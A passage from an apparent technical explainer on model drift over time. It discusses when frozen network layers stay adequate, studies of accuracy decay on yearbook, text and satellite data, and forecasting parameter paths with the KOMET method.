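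Starting from an old network can also do harm. *SWIFT* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning another forecasting network, Chronos-2, makes its predictions worse on certain datasets. Meta-learning instead uses the historical data to train a starting point specifically for quick adaptation. On seismic recordings, *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) found that such starting points reached good solutions in few training rounds, though some then began to overfit.

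If the analyst freezes a network, the last hidden layer may not supply the best features. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, with few labels, classifiers trained on features from a middle layer consistently beat retraining the last layer. The middle features also seemed to change less between environments. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an image network. The network's final features worked well on images close to the original training data, but its middle layers became more useful as the images became less similar.

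### Why a frozen layer may not be stable

The analyst chooses to freeze a layer, and a good result afterwards does not show that the layer is stable. With few labels, freezing a layer that has drifted can still give better predictions than re-estimating it, just as keeping the old value of a linear coefficient can when the coefficient is below its break-even point.

If there are plenty of new labels, a better check is to retrain the last layer on them and compare the result with a network whose layers are all trained on them. If the two are equally accurate, the frozen features are still adequate. The bird example nearly passes this test. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% after retraining the last layer, about the same as the 91.9% for a network with all its layers trained on balanced images. Even equal accuracy would show only that the features are adequate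 for that particular change.

Studies of data ordered in time show that stability depends on the task. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on later periods without adapting them. One task was to classify the sex of students in US yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. The most accurate convolutional networks scored about 93% on portraits from the training period but lost almost 14 percentage points on later ones. Classifiers built on frozen pretrained encoders started from a lower accuracy and lost 7.9 to 10.4 points.

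This may overstate the stability of the frozen features. Some of the encoders were trained on large collections of web images, which probably included styles from after the last training portraits. Low decay also does not by itself show that a model is good, since the model that decayed least was a small, simple network that had never been accurate.

Their text experiments show more directly that the same frozen layers can be relatively stable for one task and unstable for another. The frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 gave the steadiest predictions when inferring star ratings from Amazon reviews. But when assigning scientific papers to subject categories, it lost 6.5 points on later papers, about twice as much as most other models.

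Accuracy can fall even if the relation has not changed, because later cases may be harder to classify. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two causes by dividing the old model's accuracy in the new period by that of a model trained on that period. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, but a newly trained model reaches only 85%, the ratio is 0.94, and ten of the fifteen lost points reflect harder cases. They argue that portraits of men and women in the yearbook data became harder to tell apart over the decades.

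On satellite images, a network fine-tuned year by year kept at least 60% of a newly trained model's accuracy for about five years after its last update. The 60% threshold is lenient because, with two equally common classes, random guessing is 50% accurate, which is already 56% of the accuracy of a newly trained model that reaches 90%.

### Forecasting the parameters

If the parameters have followed a regular path, the analyst can extrapolate it instead of waiting for new labels. Hoover, James and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*, retrained small networks with 17 or 27 parameters at each of 300 time steps, using 1,600 labelled cases per step. They reduced the resulting paths to between five and ten combinations of parameters, fitted a linear rule for how these changed from one step to the next,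 and applied it for another 100 steps. On six simulated datasets, the forecast networks had an average accuracy of 98.1% to 100%, close to that of networks retrained at every step, while networks with frozen weights scored 33% to 61%. However, five of the datasets repeated every 100 steps, and the method was given this period in advance. In the sixth, the classes kept moving apart, and the standard version failed because its linear rule could multiply errors by 1.94 at each step, or about 770 times in ten steps. Removing a straight-line trend before fitting the rule solved the problem, but only because the trend continued in the test period. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) likewise assumes smooth, moderate changes between neighbouring periods. An abrupt change, such as the pandemic's effect on rents, breaks that assumption, so the analyst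 needs new labels to re-estimate the drifting part.
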